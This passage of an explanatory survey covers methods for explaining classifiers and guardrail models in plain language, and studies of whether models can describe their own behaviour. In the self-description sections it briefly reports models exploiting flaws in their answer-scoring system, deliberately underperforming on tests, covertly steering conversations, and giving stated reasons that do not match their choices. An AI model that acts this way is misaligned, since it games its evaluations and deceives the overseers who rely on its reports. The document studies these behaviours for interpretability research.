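A phrase that separates existing texts may describe something that only occurs alongside the feature that affects the classifier's output. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, therefore test each description on texts written for that purpose. Their method, SASC, describes text modules, which are anything that turns a text into a number, such as a neuron or a spam filter that estimates the probability of spam. It needs only the module's inputs and outputs.

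SASC runs every three-word sequence from a collection of texts through the module. A language model receives 30 of the 50 sequences with the highest values and suggests five descriptions. For a spam filter, the sequences might include "claim your prize" and "reply before midnight", and one description might be "urging the reader to act". The language model then writes ten sentences that fit the description and ten that don't, and SASC compares the module's average response to each set:

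score = (average response to fitting sentences − average response to other sentences) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the module's responses to the original collection. If the filter's average spam probability is 0.45 higher for the sentences that fit the description and σ is 0.3, the score is 1.5. SASC returns the description with the highest score.

To test this, Singh and colleagues built 54 modules that each measured how close a text was to a known phrase, such as "sports". SASC recovered 88% of the phrases, compared with 75% without the scoring step. SASC's success rate fell to 67% when the three-word sequences came from an unrelated collection and to 68% when the team added random noise to the module's responses. SASC described one module that responded to "ungrammatical" text as "language", perhaps because three words are too few to show bad grammar.

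Each of these modules was designed to have one short description, but a real classifier may not have one. SASC also describes only what produces the highest responses. If a filter responds to prizes and, slightly less strongly, to fake bank warnings, the description may mention only prizes.

### Several predicates with weights

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, fit several predicates together and give each one a numerical weight. Let φₖ(x) be 1 if the checking model judges predicate k to be true of text x, and 0 if not. The basic model is

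p(x) ∝ exp(w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_K φ_K(x))

so a text becomes more probable when predicates with positive weights are true of it. In the paper's example, "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" has a weight of 3.

| Text | Weighted sum | exp(sum) |
|---|---|---|
| English, not about sport | −5 | 0.007 |
| English, about sport | −2 | 0.14 |
| Another language, not about sport | 0 | 1 |
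| Another language, about sport | 3 | 20.1 |

A given Spanish article about sport is therefore about 20 times as probable as a given Spanish article about something else. To classify texts, the method uses a separate set of weights for each label and turns the sums into probabilities with softmax, which is logistic regression on yes-or-no answers. If the labels come from a black-box classifier, the result is a global surrogate that a person can read as a short list of phrases and weights.

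Training can adjust weights gradually, but it can't change the predicate "is about sport" into "is about football" in small steps. The method therefore starts with a direction in an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content, and adjusts that direction by gradient descent. It then sorts texts by how well they match the direction and prompts a language model to describe what the best-matching texts have in common. It keeps the suggested predicates whose truth values correlate strongly with the match. Finally, it repeatedly drops the least useful predicate and searches for a replacement.

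The team tested this on 5,000 news articles in 20 classes, each defined by a topic, a place and a language. The learned predicates matched the true ones with an average F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.51 when the team simply asked a language model for predicates. The method still missed some distinctions. When it sorted encyclopedia entries by topic, the closest match for both "animal" and "plant" was "a specific species of plant or animal". The method is also slow because the checking model has to answer for every combination of text and candidate predicate, which takes 50,000 answers for 1,000 texts and 50 candidates.

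In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart combine the same two methods to explain models that choose between two answers. A language model names the concepts, and an interpretable regression weights them.

It is uncertain how much such phrases can capture. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) studied how GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose the better of two answers. They computed 32 numerical features of the difference between the answers and had a language model describe each feature from five examples. A description passed if a second model, using only the description, tended to pick the answer the feature indicated on 100 further pairs.

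The most readable set had 18 features with a passing description. It scored 0.61 to 0.66 at predicting the models' choices, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features trained to predict those choices scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of the 32 received a passing description. Much of the useful information was therefore in features that the language model couldn't adequately describe.

### CLoVE: reasons for and against a label

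*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, by Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues at IBM, applies the propose-and-check idea to guardrail models, which are language models that label prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. Its local method, CLoVE, gives reasons for and against each label. The paper's main example is the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?", which a guardrail model wrongly labels harmful.

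CLoVE begins with a generator, a separate language model that argues for each possible label and then condenses the arguments into short concepts. Guardrail models often can't do this themselves, because many of them output only a label. LIME then finds the words that push the guardrail model towards each label. In the example, these are "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless. Another language model, the verifier, receives one concept at a time with the list of words and answers whether the words support the concept. CLoVE discards the concepts that fail and assembles the rest:

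harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry

The second half helps whoever maintains the guardrail by suggesting an exception to add. An explanation that listed only "cutting off heads" would not show that anything in the question supported the opposite label.

### GloVE: merging the local rules

A thousand local explanations are too many to read, so the team's global method, GloVE, merges them. It builds a graph with each concept as a point, separating concepts that support "harmful" from those that support "harmless". It links each BECAUSE concept to every DESPITE concept from the same explanation.

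GloVE then repeatedly picks a cluster of similar concepts that support the same label and has a language model suggest names for the cluster. The tool FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept entails each name, in the way that "stabbing" entails "physical violence". GloVE chooses the name that the most concepts entail, merges those concepts into one point and moves their links to it.

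Suppose one explanation is "harmful BECAUSE stabbing DESPITE video game" and another is "harmful BECAUSE beating DESPITE film script". Merging them gives the rule "harmful IF physical violence DESPITE video game, film script". This rule also covers a beating in a video game, a combination that neither explanation included.

The word DESPITE is misleading because most readers would take it to mean "even if". GloVE applies such a rule only when the main concept and at least one of the DESPITE concepts are present, so our example means "physical violence AND (video game OR film script)". It doesn't apply to a plain request for help with beating someone up, which a separate rule has to cover. GloVE writes a rule without a DESPITE part only for a concept that has no links.

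The entailment check also favours vague names, because it removes names that don't fit the cluster but does not penalise names for being too general. For example, "stabbing", "beating" and "insulting" all entail "harmful behaviour", but only the first two entail "physical violence", so the check favours the broader name.

Gajcin and colleagues prove that merging preserves the links between concepts, and they give a lower bound on the probability of each merged concept. Each round of merging multiplies the bound by the entailment threshold t, so with t = 0.9, ten rounds multiply it by about 0.35. Both results relate the merged rules to the local explanations. If those explanations are wrong about the guardrail model, the merged rules preserve the mistake.

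### How closely GloVE matches two guardrail models

The team explained two guardrail models, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's LlamaGuard. It compared GloVE with GELPE, which builds rules from influential words. The table shows fidelity on seven collections of prompts and answers used to test harm detection.

| Collection | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
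|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE led on six collections and tied on the seventh. For LlamaGuard, it led on only one, and GELPE led on five. But GloVE was much better at finding the texts that LlamaGuard classified as harmful. On XSTest, its F1 score was 0.66, compared with 0.08 for GELPE.

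The highest scores are the least informative. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench consist of requests that a chatbot should refuse, so a competent guardrail model labels nearly all of them harmful, and a surrogate that labels every request harmful has a fidelity close to 1. Gajcin and colleagues don't report this baseline, but their ablation without the entailment check gives some indication of it. The unchecked rules for Granite Guardian had a fidelity of 0.05 on AgentHarm and 0.0 on SimpleSafetyTests, with an F1 score of 0 on both, which means that the rules and the guardrail model never both labeled a request harmful.

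The most likely explanation is that the unchecked rules labeled everything harmless, while Granite Guardian labeled about 95% of AgentHarm and all of SimpleSafetyTests harmful. If so, always answering "harmful" would have beaten GloVE on both datasets and GELPE's 0.22 on SimpleSafetyTests by a wide margin, so GloVE's large lead on SimpleSafetyTests mostly reflects GELPE's weak performance.

On the four collections that mix harmful and harmless texts (BeaverTails, OpenAIMod, SafeRLHF and XSTest), GloVE's average fidelity was 0.78 for Granite Guardian and 0.65 for LlamaGuard. GELPE's averages were 0.63 and 0.66. These figures are a better guide to what the rules capture, though always giving the same answer may still score well. For LlamaGuard on OpenAIMod, the unchecked rules had a fidelity of 0.73 and an F1 score of 0. If these scores are correct, LlamaGuard called at least 73% of the texts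 harmless, so always answering "harmless" would have beaten both methods.

But in the same set of results, GloVE has a fidelity of 0.56 and an F1 score of 0.60 on OpenAIMod. These scores are possible only if GloVE and LlamaGuard both labeled the same third or so of the texts "harmful", so LlamaGuard could have labeled at most 67% harmless. The figures can't all come from the same texts and labels, so they are not enough to determine the baseline.

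The ablation gives mixed support to the entailment check. For Granite Guardian, removing the check lowered fidelity on six collections, two of them by a large amount, and raised it from 0.93 to 1.0 on HarmBench. For LlamaGuard, removing it lowered fidelity from 0.77 to 0.32 on SafeRLHF and from 0.75 to 0.57 on BeaverTails, but raised it from 0.56 to 0.73 on OpenAIMod and from 0.57 to 0.69 on XSTest. Results also vary between runs, with the full method's fidelity in the ablation differing from that in the main results by up to 0.09, so small differences between methods mean little.

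Gajcin and colleagues also present the rules as robust to changes in wording. After they padded OpenAIMod texts with unrelated content, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 0.29, while the rules' accuracy rose by 0.04. This robustness would be useful if the rules were meant to replace the guardrail model, but it is a defect in an explanation of the model, because the padding changed the model's behaviour and the rules did not reflect that change.

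### What the verifier checks

CLoVE's verifier checks only whether a concept fits a list of words, and it never queries the guardrail model. This is weaker than the paper's claim that CLoVE verifies that its concepts are "causally sufficient to flip the outcome". The words "cut off", for example, may fit "violence", "butchery" or "distressing imagery" equally well. Only LIME alters the text and measures the guardrail model's response, and it tests only words. The concept "genuine inquiry" is only loosely linked even to its words, since "fish" and "cooking" are weak evidence of whether the person is sincere.

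A causal test would change the concept and check whether the label changes. For example, one could give the guardrail model the prompt "How do I cut off the stems of some flowers I am arranging?", which keeps "cut off" but has no distressing imagery. If the model still labels it "harmful", the imagery was probably not needed for that label. The ablation is not such a test, because it removes only the entailment check in GloVE and leaves the word check in CLoVE in place.

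Plausible reasons often fail when researchers test them by editing the text. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers for use in training. For pairs of answers with different scores, GPT-4o proposed behaviours that might explain the difference, such as giving a concrete example. A language model then added the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one, and the reward model scored both new versions.

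A correct reason should raise the first score and lower the second. Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's reasons did both. He and colleagues then trained smaller models to prefer reasons like those that had passed, which raised the rate to between 38% and 48%. Some correct reasons may have failed because the rewriting was clumsy or changed something else, but a language model's agreement that a reason sounds right is still no substitute for the test.

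### Rules that run as code

A language model can also write rules that can be applied without a language model. In *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026), a language model writes regular expressions, which are exact patterns of characters that any computer applies the same way every time. One rule finds case numbers in court decisions by looking for "no." followed by four to six digits, a slash and two to four more digits, as in "no. 6210/73".

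RuleChef gives the language model a task description and labelled examples, runs the rules the model writes, and groups their errors by type. The language model then proposes corrections, and RuleChef keeps a correction only if it passes a test on separate examples. When two rules conflict and neither has a higher priority, RuleChef uses the rule with the higher precision on those separate examples, corrected for small samples. At the usual 95% confidence level, a rule that was right 2 times out of 2 counts as having a precision of 0.34, and one that was right 95 times out of 100 counts as 0.89.

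In observation mode, the labels come from an existing black-box model. The team tested this on questions from bank customers, which a language model sorted by purpose with 98% accuracy. After observing 10 of the model's answers, RuleChef had 14 rules that covered 20.5% of the test questions. After 50 answers, it had 40 rules that covered 49.5%, and the rules were right 96% of the time when they applied. The 96% measures agreement with the correct labels rather than the model's labels, but the two rarely differ because the model is so accurate.

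The limits are clearest in a second task, finding personal information in court decisions. In one experiment, the rules reached an F1 score of 83.5% for dates, quantities and case numbers, but only 44.4% for people, organisations, places and other categories that depend on meaning. A pattern can find a name after "Mr" or a place after "lives in", but no pattern covers every way a text can mention an organisation.

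A rule in this form is easier to correct than a vague phrase. One rule for quantities also matched case numbers such as "1432/03", and its F1 score was 5.7%. Kovács and colleagues attached one sentence of feedback to the rule, that such numbers are never quantities, and the score rose to 35.6% after a round of repairs. The rules also run in 0.6 milliseconds per document, while a language model takes about 1,500. But a harm detector depends on conditions such as "asks how to make a weapon", which have no workable regular expression.

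### How much of the work the checking model does

A person or a model has to judge whether a text satisfies a natural-language predicate such as "contains distressing imagery", whereas a program can apply a regular expression without any such judgment. The fidelity of a plain-language rule set therefore depends on both the rules and the model that applies them, and a different model could give a different figure.

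The least informative rule would be "if the text is harmful, then harmful". A capable checking model could apply it and agree with a guardrail model on most texts, but this wouldn't explain how the guardrail model decides, because the checking model would be judging harm for itself. The condition "contains the word 'knife'" is at the opposite extreme, since anyone can apply it and get the same result. Concepts such as "distressing imagery" and "harmful behaviour" are somewhere in between, and GloVE's preference for broad names moves its rules towards the uninformative end. A high fidelity score therefore isn't enough to tell whether a rule set describes the classifier or the checking model is doing the classification itself.

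The checking model can also lower fidelity by making mistakes. If a rule has three conditions and the model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, it gets all three right only 73% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. People disagree about such conditions too. Zhong and colleagues cite research in which annotators from different social backgrounds disagreed about what counts as offensive. In 2024, Zhong and colleagues noted that earlier work on classifiers built from such predicates had implicitly assumed that models interpret the phrases as people do.

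A subtler problem is leakage, which *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes for classifiers built on concepts. Leakage occurs when a model's outputs for a concept carry information about the final label that is unrelated to the concept's meaning. For example, a model that checks whether a text mentions a weapon might output "yes" for a kitchen knife in a threat and "no" for the same knife in a recipe. "Mentions a weapon" would then partly mean "is threatening", and a rule that used it would seem more powerful than its wording justifies.

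The paper proposes a way to measure whether the model's answers contain information about the label beyond the concepts' true values. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label. Starting with the weakest concepts, it trains one simple classifier on their true values and another on the model's answers, then adds further concepts step by step. If the model's answers predict the label better than the true values do, they contain extra information. The test requires true values for every concept, which people usually have to supply.

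Factual predicates reduce the problem. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe texts with 483 concepts such as "ammunition", which record what a text mentions, not whether it is harmful. An embedding model marks the concepts closest to each text, about ten on average. The method then learns rules made of ANDs joined by ORs, which label a text unsafe if it matches any of the rule's combinations of concepts and safe otherwise. All classifiers share the same concept labels, so differences between their rules can't come from different readings of a concept.

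Oesterling and colleagues fitted such rules to five language models that labelled chatbot answers about drugs and weapons. The rules agreed with the models on 71% to 83% of the answers but caught only 47% to 78% of those that the models labelled unsafe. The team also had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts behind the label. The rules and the classifier usually still agreed with each other after the edit, which is better evidence for the rules than agreement on unedited texts. But GPT-4o sometimes just added a note that the text was fictional, and in those cases a changed label is weak evidence about the concepts.

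Factual predicates still depend on the embedding model, which can mark the wrong concepts. However, they make its errors easier to find, because a person can check whether a text mentions ammunition far more easily than whether it is harmful.

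## Rules a language model states about its own classifications

If the classifier is a language model that can answer questions, one can have it label some texts and then ask which rule it used. This is more direct than having a second model propose conditions, and it takes only one more query. But language models can produce a plausible rule for almost any set of labels, so a rule's plausibility is weak evidence that the model followed it.

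### Stating a known rule

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested this with rules they had chosen, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". Their data set, ArticulateRules, has 29 types of rule. A program uses one rule to label strings of five words or numbers as true or false. The model is given a few dozen labelled strings and labels a new one. In a separate prompt, it is given labelled strings and has to identify the rule, either by choosing between two descriptions or by writing its own.

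A model can get the labels right by following a rule other than the intended one, so the team also tested it on altered strings, for example by replacing "cat" with "gato" or "paris" with "parisian". A model that still gives the right labels probably uses something close to the intended rule. If a model stated a different rule that described its labels on both ordinary and altered strings, the team counted the statement as correct.

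The table shows average accuracy on the three types of rule that each model classified best. GPT-3 and its smaller version Curie date from 2020, and GPT-4 from 2023.

| Model | Labels, ordinary strings | Labels, altered strings | Rule, two choices | Rule, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 93.8% | 76.1% | 43.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-3 | 99.0% | 89.8% | 44.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93.1% | 100% | 71.9% |

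GPT-3 classified almost as well as GPT-4 on these rules, but it did no better than guessing when choosing between two descriptions.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) improved GPT-3's labels much more than its statements of the rules. After 300 examples, it labelled ordinary strings with over 90% accuracy for 20 of the 29 types of rule, up from 5. Sherburn and colleagues then trained it on altered strings as well, using the ten types on which it had made no mistakes. When asked to state the rule in its own words, this model failed on all 200 test cases. They next trained it on correct statements of rules from all but one type and tested it on the type they had left out. It still scored 0% on seven of the ten types and exceeded 15% on only one. They concede that training on ten types offers little variety and that they may not have tried hard enough.

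GPT-4's success is harder to interpret than GPT-3's failure, because the prompt that asks for the rule contains labelled examples, and anyone who reads them can work out "contains the word 'lizard'" without having classified anything. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't show whether a model is reporting on its own processing or giving the most likely description of the examples.

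A model that labels texts correctly may have no short rule to report. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that some models learn logical classification rules about as well as people do. It cautions that the models may be computing a complicated function that has no simple wording, and that people also learn rules they cannot state.

### Describing a habit learned in training

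Researchers can prevent a model from inferring the rule from examples in its prompt by teaching it the behaviour in training and then asking about it without showing examples, as Betley and colleagues did in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). Models they fine-tuned on examples of risky choices, for example, described themselves as risk-seeking, although the training data never described this tendency.

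In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used three of the same settings with openly available models of 9 to 32 billion parameters. When a model was trained on gambles, all its answers about its attitude to risk matched the training. A model trained to write insecure code acknowledged this in 82% to 85% of its answers. Models trained to steer a conversation until the other person said a secret word revealed the word in 56% to 72% of their answers.

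The same study found that adding one fixed list of numbers to a model's internal activations reproduced nearly all of this effect. A constant push towards the idea of risk could therefore make a model choose gambles and also answer "risk" when asked about itself, without the answer depending on the choices. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe the general problem that training can produce a habit and a correct description of it through separate mechanisms.

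A single word such as "risk" is also a very coarse description. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between two options of one kind, such as condos, that differed in five attributes. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100 and chose the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

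Here x₁ to x₅ are the option's attributes, such as ceiling height, on a common scale. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. The team then used each model's later choices to estimate the weights it had learned, and asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it weighted each attribute.

The correlation between stated and learned weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, it was close to zero (0.10 and −0.01), so the models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense. Training on the correct weights for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. Even a correlation of 0.74 accounts for only about 55% of the variation in the weights, so an individual stated weight can be far off.

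In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the task with the open model Qwen3 and found that accurate statements can appear long after the behaviour they describe. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter version's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions also learned to choose well, but their stated weights ended up negatively correlated with their choices, a result the team could not explain.

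Training aimed directly at self-description works better. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known habits, then trained one small add-on that made all of them describe their own habits. With the add-on, Qwen3 models correctly described habits the add-on had not been trained on 37.7% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without it, models of every size scored below 10%.

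The descriptions still had gaps and errors. One model had learned 52 related habits that exploited flaws in the system that scored its answers. Its descriptions covered 16 of these habits with the add-on and 2 without, but even with the add-on they never included the aim that connected them. Among models that did not deliberately underperform on tests, 15.8% of responses still falsely described the model as doing something similar.

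### Whether an outsider would do as well

A correct self-description is better evidence of self-knowledge if an outsider with the same information could not have produced it. Psychologists have long used this comparison. Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977 that people's explanations of their own behaviour were often no more accurate than observers' guesses.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model predicts its own answers better than another model does. They trained one model to predict facts about its own answers, such as the second character of its reply to a given prompt. They then trained a different model to predict the same facts about the first, and tested both on new kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted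 itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap.

This is good evidence that the models had information the outsider lacked, but that information may not help much to explain a classification. A model could work out its reply internally and report the second character without access to the reasons for the reply. The advantage disappeared when the task was to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change the model's answer. Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%.

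*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for ordinary prompts. An AI agent looked for odd behaviour in a model's responses and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train two 8-billion-parameter models to predict which edits would change their own behaviour. Each model also learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

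A model may be able to answer even questions about its internal states without access to those states. In one kind of experiment, researchers derive labels from a model's activations, show the model some labelled sentences and ask it to label new ones. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the model. When they changed the labels so that the meaning of the sentences no longer helped predict them, the model's performance fell close to chance.

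Two other studies do find that models have an advantage in describing themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a Llama model learned to describe its own internal features from far fewer examples than another model needed. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel reply that a model is already built to work with its own activations, while another model must first learn to interpret them, so the result need not involve anything like introspection. The result of *Introspective Coupling* (2026) is harder to explain this way. The study trained models to predict how edits would change their answers. When the models' behaviour drifted, their predictions matched the new behaviour better than the behaviour they had been trained to report.

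*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that models can have such privileged access on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably.

### Using the explanation to predict other answers

A stated reason can also be useful if it tells a reader what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted the answer to a similar case that differed in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without. If a₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and a₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

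gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors, so its gain is 33%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

The team also replaced each explanation with one from an outside model that had given the same answer. For the best three models in each of five families, the average gain was 30.2% to 35.9% with the model's own explanation and 28.0% to 33.2% with the outside model's. The model's own explanation was better in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points, so the outside model's explanation provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. This outside model had less information than the one in *Looking Inward*, because it was not trained on the other model's behaviour. A better-informed outside model might close the remaining gap.

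Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. A rule of sparing the women predicts both answers, while the stated principle predicts only the first.

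Training models to give better explanations hasn't solved this problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on written explanations from their experiments. The trained models' explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Hypothesis or report

An analyst who can query the classifier freely can treat its stated rule as a hypothesis and test it by editing texts, as He and colleagues did with the reasons that GPT-4o proposed. The analyst then doesn't need to settle whether the classifier has access to its own reasons. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, at one or two dollars.

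The source of the statement matters more when nobody can run the test, for example because the behaviour is too rare to observe. Morris and Plunkett argue that a report that depends on the state it describes is more likely to stay accurate in unfamiliar situations than a memorised fact such as "I am risk-seeking".

Sherburn and colleagues suggested testing for such dependence by looking for parts of the network that contribute to both a model's labels and its statements. Atkinson and colleagues have since tried something similar. They built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, where only one model in each pair accurately described the weights it used in choosing. They estimated how much each trained component contributed to the choices and to the descriptions, then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means they are proportional. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate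 models and 0.08 for the others.

The two groups' scores overlap, so the test can't yet show whether a particular model's statement is genuine. All the accurate models also started from a later stage of training than the inaccurate ones, which might explain some of the difference. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model that gives the right weights for reasons unrelated to how it chooses.

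## Rules drawn from a model's internal activations

Activations are the numbers that a model computes on the way from the text to the label. Rules built from them can sometimes distinguish two classifiers that give the same labels for different reasons, which rules fitted only to labels can't do.

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) trained a network to recognise simple email addresses. It labelled all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but it also accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which have no @ sign. A search guided by the network's internal states found each of these strings in under four seconds, while random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds.

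### Automata from recurrent networks

The email network was a recurrent network, which updates a list of numbers called its state after reading each symbol. The state after the last symbol determines the label. A finite-state automaton works the same way but has a finite number of possible states, so one can draw it as a diagram. For example, an automaton that accepts strings of 0s and 1s without "000" needs four states, one each for having just read no zeros, one zero or two zeros, and one for having rejected the string. Every such automaton is equivalent to a regular expression, the kind of pattern that RuleChef writes.

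Weiss and colleagues extract an automaton with L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns from two kinds of query. The first is whether the network accepts a particular string, which one can answer by running it. The second is whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all strings, which nobody can check completely.

To approximate the second answer, the method divides the network's possible states into regions and treats each region as one state of a second automaton. It then looks for a string on which the two automata disagree and runs the network on that string to see which is right. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* corrects it. Otherwise, the method splits one of the second automaton's regions in two. Andrews and colleagues would call this method eclectic because it uses the network's labels to resolve each disagreement and its internal states to guide the search.

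The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of seven small languages that are common benchmarks. For networks trained on random ten-state automata, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of strings on average, even when the strings were 1,000 symbols long. An older method, which divides every number in the network's state into two intervals, often produced automata with more than 60,000 states and did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

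Some languages are too complex for any finite automaton to recognize exactly. Balanced brackets are one example, because checking them requires counting how many brackets are open, and that number has no upper limit. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks trained on this task. The automata handled up to eight levels of nesting and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings.

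The method also failed to find a small automaton for the email network. After about three minutes it had built one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The network had learned something much more complicated than the intended pattern. These experiments used alphabets of 2 to 38 symbols. A language model's vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, so an automaton for ordinary text would need far more transitions.

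### Why transformers do not fit this form

BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers, which process all the tokens of an input together instead of passing a state from one token to the next. Their attention layers can move information directly between distant tokens. A token's initial list of numbers also depends on its position, so a symbol does not have the single fixed effect it has in an automaton.

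Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, work around this by training a recurrent network to reproduce both BERT's labels and the vector (list of numbers) that BERT's last layer uses to represent a whole string. They then extract an automaton from the recurrent network.

The team trained BERT on 16 simple languages. For the 11 that BERT learned, the automaton agreed with it on 95% to 100% of strings. For four of the other five, agreement was between 69% and 76%. The fifth was parity, which BERT labelled no better than chance. On parity, the automaton agreed with BERT on 99.6% of strings, although the recurrent network it came from agreed on only 49.9%. The automaton's high agreement therefore can't be due to the network being a good substitute for BERT. BERT may have given nearly every string the same label.

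Some of the automata for poorly learned languages had around 30 states, though a correct one typically needs fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT memorised common patterns instead of learning the simple rule. But for binary numbers divisible by three, the recurrent network that stood in for BERT matched it on only 65% of strings, so many of the extra states may come from the recurrent network's own errors.

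### Rules inside an attention layer

A different approach derives the form of the rules from the attention equations. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) do this for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. Because GPT-2 predicts the next token rather than classifying text, their rules explain components of the model rather than classification labels.

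Each attention layer consists of several heads. For the current token, a head gives every token so far a weight and adds up their information in proportion to those weights. The result is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. Friedman and colleagues therefore use a sparse autoencoder, another network that learns to rewrite such lists as combinations of a few recurring patterns, called features. One feature, for example, is active on "com" at the end of a web address.

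In simplified form, a feature's activation at token t is

activation = max(0, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ)

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₜ))

The value score vᵢ measures how strongly token i raises or lowers the feature's activation. The attention score sᵢ measures how well token i matches the current token's query. The second formula turns the attention scores into weights that add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it.

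Three types of rule follow from this:

- A skip-gram rule arises when an earlier token has a high attention score and a positive value score. One feature becomes active when "If" appears somewhere before "then", with any words in between.
- An absence rule arises when another token has a high attention score but a value score near or below zero. It draws weight away from the token that activates the feature, so the feature is active only if this distractor is missing.
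- A counting rule arises when promoting and suppressing tokens compete, so that the outcome depends on how many there are of each.

The web address feature has the skip-gram rule "'://' … 'com'", but the word "twitter" suppresses it. The feature is active on "http://video.cnbc.com" and not on "http://twitter.com". To illustrate the suppression with invented numbers and the formulas above, suppose that "://" has an attention score of 2 and a value score of 1, that "twitter" has an attention score of 3 and a value score of −0.1, and that five other tokens have scores of 0 for both.

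| Copies of "twitter" | Weight on "://" | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0 |

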